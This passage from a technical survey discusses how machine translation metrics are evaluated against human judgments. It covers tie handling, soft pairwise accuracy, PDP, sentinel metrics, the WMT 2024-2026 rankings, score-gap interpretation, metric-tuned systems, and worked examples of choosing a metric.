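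In the second row, the systems are practically equal by both human and metric scores, but ordinary pairwise accuracy counts the pair as an error. Outliers have little influence on soft pairwise accuracy because p-values lie between 0 and 1.

WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. When Thompson and colleagues removed systems at random from six WMT datasets, the ranking of metrics changed less under this statistic than under ordinary pairwise accuracy in all six. A stable ranking can still be wrong, however. The human p-value also depends on how many segments people have scored. If two systems differ slightly and few segments have gold scores, the p-value may stay near 0.5. A metric that correctly detects the difference with near certainty then gets only about half the credit.

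### Tied scores

Single translations often have tied scores, though the average scores of whole systems almost never tie. MQM scores are sums of a few fixed penalties, and many translations have no marked errors. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) counted the ties in WMT's 2022 data. Among pairs of translations of the same source text, 53% had equal MQM scores for English to German, 42% for Chinese to English and 44% for English to Russian. In most of these ties, both translations had no marked errors.

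Metrics differ greatly in how often they give equal scores. For English to German, COMET-22, which outputs decimal scores, tied 1.3% of the pairs. GEMBA with GPT-4, which tends to output one of a few round numbers, tied 69.6%.

Versions of Kendall's tau treat ties in different ways. Let C and D be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, G the pairs tied only in the gold scores, M those tied only in the metric scores, and B those tied in both. WMT used the first of these formulas in 2021 and 2022, and the second in most earlier years:

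τ_b = (C − D) ÷ √[(C + D + G) × (C + D + M)]

τ₁₀ = (C − D − M) ÷ (C + D + M)

Neither formula has B in the numerator, so a metric gets no credit for recognising that two translations are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues proposed a segment-level form of pairwise accuracy that gives this credit:

accuracy with ties = (C + B) ÷ (C + D + G + M + B)

They illustrate the difference with six translations that have penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

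| | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged correctly, out of 15 | 14 | 9 |
| τ_b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| τ₁₀ | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The second metric invents differences between four perfect translations, yet τ₁₀ gives it the highest possible value.

τ_b also can't be computed when a metric gives all the translations of a source text the same score, because the formula then divides by zero. WMT left such texts out of the average, so a metric's average could exclude difficult texts if it tied all their translations. Deutsch and colleagues showed how to exploit this by sorting the scores of MetricX, the best metric of 2022, into a few bands. This raised its average τ_b by a large margin, although it only removed information from the scores. Leaving out tied texts also affected actual results. MaTESe, a metric that marks errors, had a higher τ_b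 than MetricX (0.281 against 0.270), but its average covered only 773 source texts, compared with 1,133 for MetricX. On those 773 texts, MetricX had a τ_b of 0.296.

Accuracy with ties has the opposite bias, because metrics with decimal scores almost never produce an exact tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats two translations as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold. For each metric, the procedure tries every score difference in the data as the threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

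The table shows the effect on the English-to-German ranking. It had 18 entries, including a dummy metric that declares every pair a tie:

| Metric | Pairs it ties | Place by τ_b | Place by τ₁₀ | Place by accuracy with tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 69.6% | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| MetricX | 0.7% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Dummy metric | 100% | 17 | 18 | 18 |

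The best threshold depends on the dataset. For Chinese to English, the threshold that suited the 2021 data did not work well on the 2022 data, probably because ties had risen from 23% to 41% of pairs. Calibrating the threshold on the test set allows a fair comparison of metrics, but users cannot rely on that same threshold to tell whether a small score difference matters on new text.

Deutsch and colleagues argue that a tie in MQM scores is much more trustworthy than one in crowd workers' DA scores. But MQM annotators also miss errors, so some of the ties between translations rated perfect must be false.

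### Pooling all translations or comparing the same source

WMT's 2021 test calculated segment-level correlation over all the translations pooled together. Earlier tests usually calculated a separate correlation for the translations of each source text and averaged the results, and later tests again compared translations of the same text.

The choice matters because some texts are harder to translate than others. Suppose three translations of an easy text have gold scores of 94, 96 and 98, and three translations of a hard one have 56, 60 and 64. A metric that gives 90 to every translation of the easy text and 60 to every translation of the hard one has a pooled correlation of 0.99. But its scores don't show which of two translations of the same text is better.

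WMT's 2024 test included sentinel metrics, which Perrella and colleagues had designed. Each of their three sentinels is trained on human scores but receives only the source text, the translation or the reference. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a source the same score. Dilanni and Deutsch report that for English to German, it had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.262 and came 13th of 26, ahead of CometKiwi (0.229), BERTScore (0.201) and BLEU (0.149). When they compared only translations of the same source, its correlation was 0.

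A developer who uses a metric to choose the best of ten translations should therefore ignore pooled correlations. They are more relevant to a translation company deciding which passages to send to a human editor. Knowing that a text is difficult helps with that decision, even if the metric cannot find the actual errors.

### Pairwise difference correlation

A drawback of averaging a separate Pearson correlation for each source text is that every text counts equally. Suppose the penalties for four translations of one text are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and for four translations of another they are 0, 5, 10 and 25. Missing the single minor error in the first set can lower a metric's average as much as failing to identify the translation with a penalty of 25 in the second. Accuracy with ties also treats 1-point and 25-point differences alike.

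Dilanni and Deutsch proposed a statistic that keeps the size of the differences without comparing translations of different texts. For every pair of translations of the same source, they subtract one score from the other, both for the gold scores and for the metric scores. They then pool these differences over all texts and calculate Pearson's r. Because they include each pair in both orders, the differences average zero, and the formula simplifies to:

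PDP = Σ(gold difference × metric difference) ÷ √[Σ(gold difference)² × Σ(metric difference)²]

PDP stands for pairwise difference Pearson. In the example, counting each pair once, the squared gold differences add up to 3 for the first text and 1,400 for the second, so the second text has far more weight. But 1,250 of the 1,400 comes from the three pairs that include the worst translation. Like Pearson's r, PDP is therefore sensitive to outliers. In Dilanni and Deutsch's tests, it was more sensitive to a single extreme score than the averaged correlation or accuracy with ties, but less sensitive to random noise spread over all the scores.

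These are the places of some metrics under all four statistics, for English to German in 2024:

| Metric | Pearson, averaged over source texts | Pearson, pooled | Accuracy with tie calibration | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MetaMetrics-MT | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| bright-qe | 14 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| COMET-22 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| BLEURT-20 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
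| BLEU | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

XCOMET and MetaMetrics-MT, which combines several other metrics, rank near the top and BLEU near the bottom whatever the statistic. The choice of statistic most affects the ranking of the metrics in between.

Dilanni and Deutsch prefer PDP partly because it ranks the translation-only sentinel lower. To find out why it does, they used the human annotations to build artificial metrics, each of which perfectly counted the errors in one MQM category and ignored the rest. Under PDP, a metric's rank depended mostly on the average severity of the errors it counted (a rank correlation of 0.74, against 0.30 for accuracy with ties). Under accuracy with ties, it depended more on the number of errors (0.66, against 0.40 for PDP). Dilanni and Deutsch think a good statistic should favour metrics that detect errors of meaning, but a publisher who wants text with few minor errors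 could reasonably prefer accuracy with ties.

They also tested both statistics on the second and third rounds of MQM annotation from 2023, with the first round as the gold standard. For English to German, the human scores came first and second under PDP but fifth and eighth under accuracy with ties. This result favours PDP if people are still better judges than metrics, an assumption that becomes harder to defend as metrics improve.

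### High scores without the source

The translation-only sentinel cannot know whether a translation is accurate. If a system turned "ten milligrams" into "a hundred milligrams", the sentinel would have no means of noticing. Yet in the final ranking for 2024, which Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) report in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, it scored 0.650, ahead of CometKiwi at 0.640, BERTScore at 0.617 and BLEU at 0.589. That ranking averages soft pairwise accuracy for systems and accuracy with tie calibration for segments over three language pairs:

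| Test | Sentinel, translation only | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, systems | 0.822 | 0.736 |
| English to German, segments | 0.517 | 0.431 |
| English to Spanish, systems | 0.785 | 0.512 |
| English to Spanish, segments | 0.683 | 0.680 |
| Japanese to Chinese, systems | 0.610 | 0.740 |
| Japanese to Chinese, segments | 0.481 | 0.435 |
| Average | 0.650 | 0.589 |

About three quarters of the sentinel's lead comes from ranking the English-to-Spanish systems. For Japanese to Chinese, BLEU ranked the systems clearly better.

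Dilanni and Deutsch suspect that this sentinel mainly detects problems with fluency and style. If systems that write well also tend to translate accurately, such a metric can rank them correctly without checking the meaning, but it would fail on a system that writes fluent mistranslations. The sentinel scored 0.785 for English-to-Spanish systems, slightly above the 0.778 of COMET-22, which uses the source and a reference as well as the translation. COMET-22's result on this test is therefore not evidence that it checks the meaning, though it may well do so.

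### Translations with few or no errors

The English-to-Spanish systems of 2024 were very good. After Freitag and colleagues excluded one outlier, 11 of the remaining 13 machine systems averaged less than one penalty point (the equivalent of one minor error) per segment. At the segment level, the metrics' accuracies barely differed. The source-only sentinel, which scores every pair as a tie, was correct on 68.0% of pairs, so that share must have had equal gold scores. BLEU was also correct on 68.0%, and the best metric on 68.9%.

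This does not prove that the metrics cannot order good translations. When a metric scores one translation higher than another, it gains credit if the order is right and loses credit if the gold scores are tied. With so many ties, ranking one translation above the other improves the metric's expected result only when the right order is more likely than a tie. Calibration therefore turns most of a metric's small differences into ties, whether or not the metric had ordered the translations correctly.

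Deutsch and colleagues suggest measuring a metric's ability to recognise ties separately from its ability to order translations that are not tied. When they did this for COMET-22 on the 2022 English-to-German data, the F1 score for ties was much higher than the one for ordering at almost every threshold. Many ties are between error-free translations, so COMET-22 seems to be better at recognising good translations than at finding the better of two unequal ones.

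The many ties also affect the final ranking. Freitag and colleagues weighted all six tests equally, but the metrics score between 0.680 and 0.689 on English-to-Spanish segments and between 0.359 and 0.838 on English-to-Spanish systems. The segment scores for that language pair therefore have almost no influence on which metric ranks first. Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that tests with a wider spread of scores can have more influence on the result.

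### Changing the mix of systems

A WMT test includes only the systems that teams submit and the organisers choose to annotate. In 2024, professional annotators scored only the submissions that did best on baseline metrics. A good system that those metrics badly underrated may therefore have been left out, in which case the test could not have shown the error.

The mix also determines how much adequacy and fluency count, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* showed with artificial systems assembled from existing translations. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, instead keep the real systems and give some of them more weight than others. They describe the balance with one number:

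β = variance of adequacy scores ÷ (variance of adequacy scores + variance of fluency scores)

β is calculated from variances between systems, so it is close to 1 when the systems differ mainly in adequacy. For any achievable β, an algorithm finds the system weights closest to equal that give that value. Soft pairwise accuracy then weights each pair of systems by the product of their weights. Shayegh and Kazemi argue that reweighting distorts the test less than using artificial systems, because sorting translations by quality to create those systems makes them unrealistically consistent, which also changes the p-values.

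Shayegh and Kazemi applied the method to several versions of MetricX and XCOMET. To limit the distortion, they allowed only weights that reduced the effective number of systems by at most one. As β varied, the ranking of the metrics changed repeatedly for Chinese to English in 2023, which had 15 systems, but hardly changed for English to German in 2024, which had 16. They chose these two datasets to show both possible outcomes, so the results are not evidence of how often either occurs.

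Shayegh and Kazemi also removed systems at random and found that, even with β held fixed, the ranking of metrics still depended on which systems were left. They do not yet know what other differences between systems are responsible.

### Differences between metrics that may be chance

With so few systems, a small lead for one metric may be due to chance. WMT tests this with another random exchange, this time of the two metrics' scores. If the exchange often produces a difference as large as the real one, the lead is not significant. Thompson and colleagues applied such a test to all 210 pairs of the 21 English-to-German metrics from 2022. Under ordinary pairwise accuracy, 108 pairs, just over half, differed significantly, compared with 163 under soft pairwise accuracy. Across six datasets, the soft version increased the number of significant differences by 31% on average.

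WMT uses these results to sort metrics into ranks. Starting from the top, it puts metrics in the same rank until one is significantly worse than any metric already there. That metric starts the next rank. In 2024, MetaMetrics-MT (0.725), MetricX-24-Hybrid (0.721) and XCOMET (0.719) shared first place.

However, two metrics in different ranks may not differ significantly. In the 2022 data, SEScore and a version of spBLEU had the same pairwise accuracy, 0.648, but SEScore was in the fourth rank and spBLEU was in the fifth because it was significantly worse than another metric in the fourth. Someone choosing between two metrics therefore needs the test result for that pair. Even a significant result applies only to the kind of text in the test set, because the random exchanges do not measure how the metrics would do on other kinds.

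## What correlation tells someone choosing a metric

People choose a metric to score translations outside the WMT test sets. The fourth premise is that a metric's agreement with people on the test set carries over to those translations. WMT's results cast some doubt on this. In 2024, MetricX and XCOMET shared first place and BLEU was near the bottom, but a year later BLEU agreed with people better than the new version of MetricX did.

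### The rankings of 2025 and 2026

For 2025, Lavie and colleagues averaged the results over 14 language pairs with reference translations. The gold scores came from ESA for 12 of them and from MQM for the other two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. For MQM, WMT (2025) set no lower limit, so a long passage with six major errors scored −30. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for systems and accuracy with tie calibration for segments:

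| Metric | How it works | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted reasoning model | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted language model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares embeddings with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Compares characters with the reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Compares words with the reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
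| MetricX-25 | Trained on human scores | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | Trained on human scores, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Language models were best at ranking whole systems, while simple comparisons with a reference did best on segments. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this difference. They point out that WMT had chosen difficult texts and a wider variety of languages, and that long passages left fewer segments to score. The choice of system-level statistic did not cause the difference, since ordinary pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same results.

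The segment statistic may have put the language models at a disadvantage. The source-only sentinel, which scores every pair of translations as a tie, was right on 19% of pairs, so about four in five pairs had unequal human scores. A judge that gives many translations the same round number gets no credit when it ties one of those unequal pairs.

For 2026, *Hy-MT3* reproduces WMT's results for eight translation directions. The gold scores came from cESA, in which annotators see several translations on one screen. The segment statistic was a form of PDP, which takes the size of score differences into account:

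| Metric | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Language models now led at both the system and segment levels, but it is unclear how much they had improved on segments, because the annotation scheme, the statistic and the languages had all changed. The references had changed too. Professionals translated nearly all of the 2025 references from scratch, while for 2026 WMT planned to correct machine output or to generate and select translations automatically. This change affects chrF and COMET-22 but not the two language models, which worked without references. In both years, the best language models ranked systems better than chrF did, and chrF ranked them better than COMET-22 did.

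### From a correlation to a choice

Someone choosing one translation system needs a metric that identifies the best one, but correlation depends on the scores of all the systems. Suppose eight systems have human scores of 90, 80, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. One metric reproduces these scores but swaps the top two, and another swaps the bottom two. Both have a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores, but only the first would lead the user to pick a system 10 points below the best.

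Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the largest loss that a correlation leaves possible when a user picks the highest-scoring system for each task. With K systems, a correlation of r can rule out the worst possible choice only if:

1 − r² < 2.92 ÷ K

A correlation of r = 0.9 stops guaranteeing anything once there are more than 14 systems. BLEU's 2002 correlation of 0.99, computed on five systems, still allows a loss of about a fifth of the human scale. Of 702 metric correlations on WMT data from 2022 to 2025, 673 were too low to guarantee anything by themselves.

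These are worst cases, and they include patterns of error that no real metric would produce. On one 2023 WMT dataset, chrF had a correlation of 0.781 across nine systems. Given the human scores, that correlation allowed a loss of up to 13.2% of the scale, but the actual loss was 1.1%.

Viola also compared statistics by how well they predict loss. Over 32 sets of WMT data, the typical Kendall's tau between ranking metrics by pairwise accuracy and ranking them from lowest to highest loss was 0.56. When metrics were ranked by Pearson's r instead, it was 0.32. Pairwise accuracy is therefore the better statistic to check first when choosing a system.

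One year's results were not always a reliable guide to the next year's. Viola used the human score differences that each metric had reversed to calculate a limit on that metric's loss. This limit held the following year in only 39 of 55 cases, while the looser limit calculated from the correlation held in 53.

### Reading a score difference

In practice, a user sees two scores, such as 84.6 and 84.2, and wants to know whether people would prefer the first system. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, studied this with 3,344 pairs of systems that Microsoft had evaluated over almost three years. The gold scores came from source-based DA. Paid bilingual annotators scored both systems' translations of the same sentences, which avoids some of the problems with WMT's DA. The table shows how often each metric preferred the same system as the annotators:

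| Difference in human scores | Pairs | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3,344 | 83.4% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Significant at the 5% level | 1,717 | 96.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Significant at the 5% level but not at 0.1% | 541 | 90.6% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Significant at the 0.1% level | 1,176 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 94.6% |

Nearly half of the pairs had no significant difference in human scores, so the correct order within those pairs is uncertain. BLEU was usually right about large differences, but it was wrong about a quarter of the 541 moderate ones, which developers often face. COMET was trained on earlier DA scores, so some of its advantage may come from a bias it shares with DA annotators.

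The human difference is unknown when someone relies on a metric alone. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, therefore started from the difference in metric scores. They extended the Microsoft collection to 6,530 pairs and, for each size of gap, took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps and counted how often the metric and the annotators agreed. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results:

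agreement = c ÷ (1 + exp(−k × gap))

Here c is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and k determines how fast agreement rises with the gap. The published values for BLEU imply that k is about 1 and c is about 0.88, so no gap is large enough for 90% agreement. With these values, BLEU matches human preference about 64% of the time when the gap is 1 point and about 87% when it is 5 points.

These are the gaps needed for several levels of agreement, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

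| Agreement with annotators | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 90% | Never | 3.05 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

A half-point lead means little in BLEU but a good deal in COMET-22. The values are approximate because the curve smooths over irregular data. Before smoothing, BLEU reached 80% agreement with annotators only at about 3.5 points. Kocmi and colleagues also tested the values on WMT data from 2022 and 2023, with MQM and DA+SQM as the gold standard. COMET-22 agreed with annotators more often than predicted, and an older, reference-free version of COMET agreed much less often. The researchers recommend the table for converting between metrics but do not promise the same agreement everywhere.

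A significance test on the metric scores answers a different question, namely whether the lead would probably persist on other sentences of the same kind. A large test set can make a tiny lead significant. In the 2025 data, which were mostly ESA scores, Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a lead must be for an 80% chance of significance:

| | BLEU | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Metric scores differ significantly | 0.87 | 0.41 |
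| Human scores differ significantly | 3.0 | 1.7 |

A lead of 1 BLEU point would probably be statistically significant, but it is far too small to expect a clear human preference for the leading system.

COMET-22's figure of 1.7 points is three times the 0.56 that gave 80% agreement in the Microsoft data, while BLEU's rose only about 30%, from 2.34 to 3.0. The 2025 criterion is stricter because it requires a significant difference in human scores, but that alone doesn't explain why COMET-22's figure rose so much more. A likely reason is that some of the 2025 systems had been tuned to COMET or similar metrics.

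### Systems tuned to the metric

When developers use a metric's score as a training reward, or to pick one of several candidate translations, they select for the metric's errors as well as for translation quality. Suppose ten translations of a sentence are equally good, and the metric's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 3.1 points above their mean, so a system that always picks the top-scoring translation gains about 3.1 points without translating any better.

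Lavie and colleagues looked for this effect by recalculating the 2025 results with only those systems that developers were unlikely to have tuned to a metric. Most of these were general-purpose language models and public translation services. The figures are soft pairwise accuracies:

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
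| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |

chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. Most of the surprising gap between them therefore depended on which systems were in the test. Tuning is probably not the whole explanation, however, because the translation-only sentinel improved even more, and developers had little reason to tune a system to it. The sentinel and COMET-22 have the same underlying language model and learned from similar human scores, so a system tuned to COMET might mislead both. The remaining systems may also have been easier to rank.

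Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training. Closely related metrics are also risky, since several metrics related to COMET correlated better with human judgments when the tuned systems were excluded. It is safer to check with chrF or an unrelated language model, even if it usually correlates less well.

### Similar systems and strong translations

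A metric's accuracy also depends on how similar the systems are. In the Microsoft data, a lead of 2 BLEU points matched human preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems came from different teams. Two versions of one system tend to use similar wording, so a difference in BLEU is more likely to come from a real improvement than good phrases that the reference lacks. System similarity affected CometKiwi much less. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU, chrF or spBLEU to compare unrelated systems.

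That advice conflicts with the WMT results of 2025 and 2026, in which chrF ranked unrelated systems better than COMET-22 did. These studies differ in their languages, annotation schemes and systems, so neither result shows which metric a particular user should prefer.

Agreement can also fall when all the translations are good. For each paragraph, Kanojia and colleagues took the translation that WMT's 2025 annotators had scored highest, then correlated metric scores with ESA scores across these translations. MetricX correlated at 0.495, XCOMET at 0.166 and CometKiwi at 0.071. A smaller range of quality lowers any correlation, but it doesn't explain why MetricX did so much better than the other two.

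Kanojia and colleagues also tested how often these metrics agreed with annotators about which of two translations was better. Across all the systems, each metric agreed in only 56% to 58% of cases, where guessing would achieve 50%. Errors in the ESA scores account for part of the disagreement. People do not do much better on strong translations. Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score three translations of each of 217 texts. On average, an annotator agreed with the gold scores on 54.7% of pairs, even though experts had derived those scores from the annotators' own. TransRubric, the team's language-model judge, agreed on 59.9%. A developer who uses a metric to choose between two good translations should expect many wrong choices.

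### Other texts and other languages

Most of the Microsoft test sets came from news, but 78 of the pairs with a significant difference in human scores came from transcripts of parliamentary discussions. On those, COMET agreed with annotators 93.6% of the time, close to its overall 96.5%. BLEU's agreement fell from 88.2% overall to 61.5%, and chrF's from 89.5% to 57.7%. Someone who chose chrF for its results on news would have done little better than chance on these pairs.

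A metric's scores for different languages are not on the same scale. Kocmi and colleagues found that COMET and BLEURT had different ranges for translation into and out of English. This makes an average over languages hard to interpret. Suppose system X scores 86 for German and 60 for Thai, and system Y scores 84 and 64. Y has the higher average, 74 against 73. But if the metric exaggerates differences in Thai, annotators might put X ahead by 3 points in German and behind by only 1 in Thai, which makes X better on average. Counting the languages in which each system wins avoids this problem, though it ignores the size of the wins.

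A correlation pooled over several languages can mislead in the same way as one pooled over source texts, because a metric can get a high correlation just by giving low scores to the harder languages. According to Lavie and colleagues, trained metrics often give low scores to languages with little training data.

The quality of the references matters too. In five of the 2025 language pairs, annotators ranked the human reference alone at the top, and in three they ranked it well below the best systems. On average, chrF's soft pairwise accuracy was 0.152 lower in those three pairs than in the five. Command R7B, a small language model that works without a reference, had an average accuracy 0.201 higher in the three pairs than in the five. The two groups also differ in other ways, but a company with poor references has good reason to test a metric that doesn't need them.

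Lavie and colleagues also tested how well metrics detect disastrous translations, which they defined as those with an ESA score below 10. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script. These are F1 scores out of 100:

| | English to Egyptian Arabic | English to Bhojpuri | English to Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
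| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| Sentinel, source only | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The source-only sentinel never sees the translation, so its score shows roughly what a user could achieve by flagging everything. For Arabic, it scores 76 because most of the translations were disasters. GPT-4.1's 74 for Serbian is therefore more impressive than chrF's 80 for Arabic, which is only 4 points above the sentinel. All these scores are somewhat optimistic because Lavie and colleagues used the human scores to choose the best threshold for each metric.

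### Whether a translation does its job

A translation can score well on a metric and still fail its reader. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, examined this with 5,624 scenes from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scene, a language model wrote about 16 yes-or-no criteria on whether a translation kept the meaning, served the speaker's purpose and suited the relationship between the speakers. The same model then judged the output of ten translation systems against these criteria. In one example, Google Translate's Korean version of an Indonesian line met only 2 of 23 criteria because it sounded too cold, but its CometKiwi score was in the top quarter.

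Across all ten systems, four metrics, including CometKiwi and GEMBA-MQM, seemed to correlate fairly well with these judgments. When each system was considered separately, the correlation was much weaker for strong systems than for weak ones. The metrics could detect a complete failure, but they often missed an unsuitable tone in an otherwise good translation.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system, 10% to 12% of the translations that a metric ranked in the top quarter met no more than 60% of the criteria. In the bottom quarter, 62% to 70% met at least 90%. This is partly because most of the system's translations are good, so many good ones must end up in the bottom quarter. Even so, a filter that rejected that quarter would mostly reject useful translations.

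The study's gold standard is open to doubt because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the criteria and judged the translations, including its own. But GEMBA-MQM also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge, so it disagrees with the checklist because the model had to answer different questions. A company that translates customer conversations could avoid this doubt by comparing metric scores with its own records, such as whether customers had to ask again.

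### A worked choice between two metrics

Suppose WMT has tested two invented metrics, A and B, on the same translations. The table shows how many pairs of systems each metric put in the right order:

| Gold scores | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Source-based DA | 88% | 84% |
| MQM | 82% | 89% |

A city council wants to choose between two translation systems, North and South, for its public notices. An online shop already has a system and wants to stop bad sentences from appearing on its product pages.

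The council needs accurate notices and does not mind plain style, so it takes the public MQM annotations for its language pair, counts only accuracy errors, and tests both metrics again. If B still leads, the council asks both suppliers whether they used A, B or a related metric to train their systems or choose their output. If South's developers used B, the council should ignore B's score for South, however high B's correlation with human judgments is.

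Suppose they used neither. Metric A puts North ahead by 0.3 points, and metric B puts South ahead by 1.1. In earlier comparisons of unrelated systems with similar gaps, A agreed with the accuracy scores 62% of the time and B 85%. If the two metrics made independent errors and the council had no earlier preference, the odds in favour of South would be:

(0.85 ÷ 0.15) ÷ (0.62 ÷ 0.38) ≈ 3.5

That is a probability of about 78%. Real metrics share some errors, so the figure is only a rough guide. It may be enough for a short trial, but for a long contract the council should pay bilingual annotators to score both systems on the same segments, taken from many notices. If the difference between the two systems' scores on a segment has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference over 400 segments has a standard error of 20 ÷ √400 = 1 point. A lead of 3 points would then be fairly clear,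 but a lead of 1 point could easily be chance.

Rankings of systems are of little use to the shop, which needs to know how many bad sentences a metric catches. WMT introduced a similar test in 2026, in which metrics label each segment as error-free or not. It scores the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With F for flagged sentences, P for passed ones, and subscripts for whether a sentence is bad or good:

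MCC = (F_bad × P_good − F_good × P_bad) ÷ √(all flagged × all passed × all bad × all good)

The shop's bilingual staff check 1,000 sentences from its own pages and find 100 that would mislead a customer. The shop then sets a threshold for each metric so that it flags 150 sentences:

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sentences flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Good sentences flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Bad sentences passed | 20 | 40 |
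| Good sentences passed | 830 | 810 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Metric A is the better filter for the shop, even though metric B correlates better with MQM scores. B's higher correlation might come from picking up minor translation errors, which help to separate strong systems but do not mislead customers.

The shop must also decide how many sentences to flag. Suppose that flagging 300 sentences with metric A, instead of 150, would catch 95 of the misleading ones instead of 80. The staff would have to check ten more sentences for each additional misleading one they found. This is worthwhile if a misleading sentence costs the shop more than ten checks do.

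The result may not hold if the shop changes its translation system. Suppose a better system produces 20 bad sentences in 1,000, and metric A still flags 80% of bad sentences and about 8% of good ones. The metric would flag 16 bad sentences and 76 good ones, so 17% of its warnings would be right, compared with 53% before. The shop would need to check a new sample and probably choose a new threshold, even though the metric and its published correlation had not changed.
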